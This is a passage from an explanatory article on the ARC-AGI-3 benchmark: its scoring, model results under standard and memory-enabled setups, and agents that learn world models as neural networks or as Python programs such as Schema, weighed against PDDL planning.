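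The designers also left out most of what would let an agent use prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing games. A language model can draft PDDL for a kitchen because it has read about kitchens, but such knowledge helps little here. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

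Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them had completed on first sight. When the foundation reports that people can solve every game, it means that each game met this standard.

The score measures how few actions the agent needs, compared with a person. If a typical successful player completes level l in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

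min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A game's score is the weighted average over its levels, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. In a game of six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first four, as efficiently as a person, scores 10/21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions as a person, it scores 12%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

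At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. An agent that completed only the introductory level of every six-level game, at human efficiency, would have scored 4.8%.

### The adapted setup

Scores rose quickly after that. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and reports on individual models:

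| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's own list does not say which setup produced Fable's 97.7%, but the figure is too high for the standard one.)

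The two setups differ in what they carry over from one turn to the next. The standard setup keeps only the text of the model's earlier replies and discards the reasoning behind them. ARC Prize defines the adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, as one that uses the model developer's memory features. These features keep the hidden reasoning between turns and condense the record when it becomes too long.

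OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor official result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the two settings on, Sol completed all six levels. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize has published both scores since September.

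Neither setup includes information about the games, and the scores suggest that memory accounts for the difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for six levels of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one, so extra reasoning added little once Astra could retain what it had already worked out.

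In an earlier experiment, the foundation hired researchers to build a harness that did include human knowledge of the games. A harness is the software around a language model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. The researchers developed theirs on three public games and then tested it on the others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another, because a strategy that people had worked out for some games didn't help in others. The adapted setup worked across 55 unpublished games, so its memory features don't require someone to add knowledge for each new domain, as the custom harness does.

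People did help in less direct ways. They divided the world into turns and a handful of actions, arranged the levels from easy to hard, and had the games signal when a level was complete. The companies may also have trained their models on similar games. GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April 2026, a month after the benchmark's launch, so it could include discussions of the public games. The scores aren't enough to determine how much such training helped.

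### A model in the weights of a network

An agent can learn to predict the results of its actions without stating a rule anywhere. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2020, did this for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. One neural network turns the current position into a list of numbers s. A second takes s and a possible move a, and computes

(r, s′) = g(s, a),

where r is the expected reward and s′ is the list for the next position. This does the same job as the STRIPS rule for s′, but g is a network and no number in s has to stand for a fact that a person could name. A search program applies g over and over to look several moves ahead, guided by further predictions of which moves are promising and how good each position is. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had the rules of chess available for its search, and MuZero had to learn a substitute for them.

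DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a neural world model. It learns how to act from sequences that the model generates, instead of searching at every move.

These systems do not need people to supply predicates. For a robot with a weak gripper, such a network could learn which lifts fail, provided the sensors show a difference. But these systems learn by making small adjustments to many weights, which normally takes long practice in each game. In ARC-AGI-3, every action counts against an agent's score, and most games take a person a few minutes. Several of the strongest agents therefore keep their weights fixed during a game and store what they discover as text or code.

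### A model written as a program

Language models made it practical to write world models in ordinary programming languages. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work. WorldCoder (2024) writes Python functions that predict the next state and the reward. It looks for programs that fit everything the agent has seen and under which the goal is reachable, so the agent has a reason to try reaching it. PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs into one probabilistic model. Like ARMS and SAM, such systems typically learned rules for a state description that people had supplied.

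Schema, the system that Zeng and colleagues built, has no such description to start from. (Its name has nothing to do with action schemas.) A language model writes a program P that finds the objects in the grid and predicts what each action will do:

(ô, z′) = P(z, o, a).

Here o is the grid that the agent sees, a is the action, and z contains what the program has to remember between turns. P returns the predicted next grid, ô, and the updated memory. The harness runs P before every action and compares the prediction with the actual grid afterward. At the first error, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the language model.

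One such error occurred on the third level of a game with the code LS20, in which the player carries a key that has to match a target. The program predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The language model then replayed the whole history through the program, and 138 of the 139 recorded transitions matched. The missing rule concerned a marker that changes the key's colour. A minimal repair, in simplified Python, would be:

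```
# before the error
def touch(marker, key):
    return key

# after the error
def touch(marker, key):
    if marker == COLOUR_CHANGER and key.colour == ORANGE:
        key.colour = BLUE
    return key
```

After the real revision, all 139 transitions matched. A breadth-first search inside the program, which uses no actions in the game, then reached 795 distinct states and found a 15-step plan for the level.

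The repair shown here is also the narrowest one possible. A rule that the marker changes every key to the next colour in some cycle would fit the same 139 transitions. Replaying them can't distinguish the two rules because, as with the false charger precondition, the data don't include a case where the rules differ. Schema lets the agent test such a case by having the search look for a way to touch the marker with a blue key, carrying out the plan, and seeing what colour the key becomes.

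The replay also keeps revisions from undoing old discoveries. In another game, an agent without it changed its program to fit the current level, and the share of the history that the program could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. When a revision explains a new transition but contradicts an old one, Seo and colleagues' system Alice, also from 2026, treats the conflict as a sign that the model lacks a distinction. The delivery robot's heavy and light parcels would produce the same kind of conflict, because the model doesn't distinguish parcels that are liftable from those that aren't.

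Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which also let a model keep notes and run code. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 45.4% to 86.1%. They then removed parts of Schema and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
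| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No check of predictions while acting | 52.4% |

The program clearly helped, but the agent's performance suffered most when nothing interrupted a plan that had gone wrong. In one case, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. Searching helped even when the model was right. On one level, an agent whose program had passed all 252 checks worked out its route without a search and took 233 actions, while the complete system took 65.

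The public games are a poor basis for a headline score. ARC Prize refuses to count results on them because designers can study them while building their systems and because they are easier than the hidden games. One prizewinner in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard. The comparison does have one advantage over the official results, because the models that Zeng and colleagues tested can't have memorised the games. Their training data end before the benchmark's launch.

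The competition provides evidence from hidden games, and its entrants had to work offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that tests guesses about a game with short batches of actions. The agent saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

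### Reasoning without a written model

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup, which adds memory but no planner, replay tool or place to run code, though ARC Prize can't see what a company runs behind its own interface. In the same setup, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. For games of this size, then, an agent can act efficiently in a world nobody has described to it without handing an explicit model to a planner.

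An explicit program seems to help most when the language model is weaker or has less time to think. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, created text games in which the player must also discover the rules. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public ones, with and without Schema:

| Reasoning effort | Games won without Schema | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|
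| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

The gap shrinks from eight games to two, partly because 21 is the highest possible score. Harder games might widen it again.

Tests on PDDL problems measure a narrower ability, because the agent is given the rules. Claude 4.6 and GLM-5 directly solved most of the problems in the renamed version of Blocksworld that Jiang and colleagues used, which shows that some language models can search through rules whose names mean nothing to them. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the agent to discover the rules, but its puzzles are small enough for a person to finish in one sitting. Size may be the more serious limit for direct reasoning. In Laule and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved none of the problems with more than 100 objects when it planned without a written model. Stronger language models would presumably do better, but ARC-AGI-3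 can't measure by how much.

### Symbols in the agents' notes

Agents that succeed without a supplied model often write something very like one. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used its own compact notation in its notes to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This matches Delivery's robot-at and hand-empty predicates, which nobody had supplied, and adds a direction. Another note lists where the player has to click for each operation. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and worked out equations for reflections.

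When it could run code, Astra went further and wrote its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program to find routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize observed such tools in every game it tried with this setup. The harness supplied a searchable record of the game, but nobody had told Astra to build a world model the way Schema does.

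This is good evidence that the agent can form useful symbolic abstractions, but it doesn't establish that the network computes with them internally. On the standard setup, notes are the only memory that survives a turn, so writing compactly would help any capable model, whatever form its knowledge takes inside. On the adapted setup, where Astra does best, even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to find activity inside the network that tracks a fact such as "empty", change that activity, and see whether the plan changes to match.

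Short symbolic statements may also not capture everything an agent uses in these games. Battleday and colleagues tried to rewrite five of the games as short strings of text to find out how much of the difficulty was visual. They couldn't preserve the logic exactly because some of it is inherently spatial.

### What a separate model still offers

The usual case for symbolic models is that they provide guarantees, any planner can reuse them and people can read them. ARC-AGI-3 weakens the argument from guarantees only where mistakes do little harm. A breadth-first search in Schema's program returns the shortest plan that the program allows, while direct reasoning doesn't guarantee this. The difference hardly matters in the games, because a wrong move loses a few points and the agent can start the level again. ARC Prize points out that the games have predictable rules and definite goals, which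 makes them much simpler than the real world. A robot in a real building can't reset its surroundings after a mistake. But the guarantees depend on the model being accurate, and Schema's agents most needed the check that compared the model with what happened.

PDDL keeps a clearer advantage in reuse, even over code. A planner can compute heuristics from a PDDL file, but it can only run a Python function forward and observe the result, so Schema's agent has to write its own heuristics or search without any. Rules learned as code do carry over to new places, at least for the agent that wrote them. In MazeBench, a large maze of connected rooms, Schema learned that the player slides on ice. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through a different room, and every step went as predicted.

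Working everything out by reasoning is also expensive at present. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. With a correct domain model, an ordinary planner can often solve a new problem of this size in well under a second, at almost no cost. Language models may become much cheaper, but a delivery robot that plans hundreds of trips a day would still have reason to record what it learns in a domain model once and use a cheaper planner to search it.

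The longer the model gets, the harder it is to inspect. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while the version that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes. The program is still a lot to review, but a person can run it, change one rule and replay the history to see what breaks. The board that approved every change to Remote Agent could have examined such a program, but not a model of the spacecraft that existed only in the agent's hidden reasoning.
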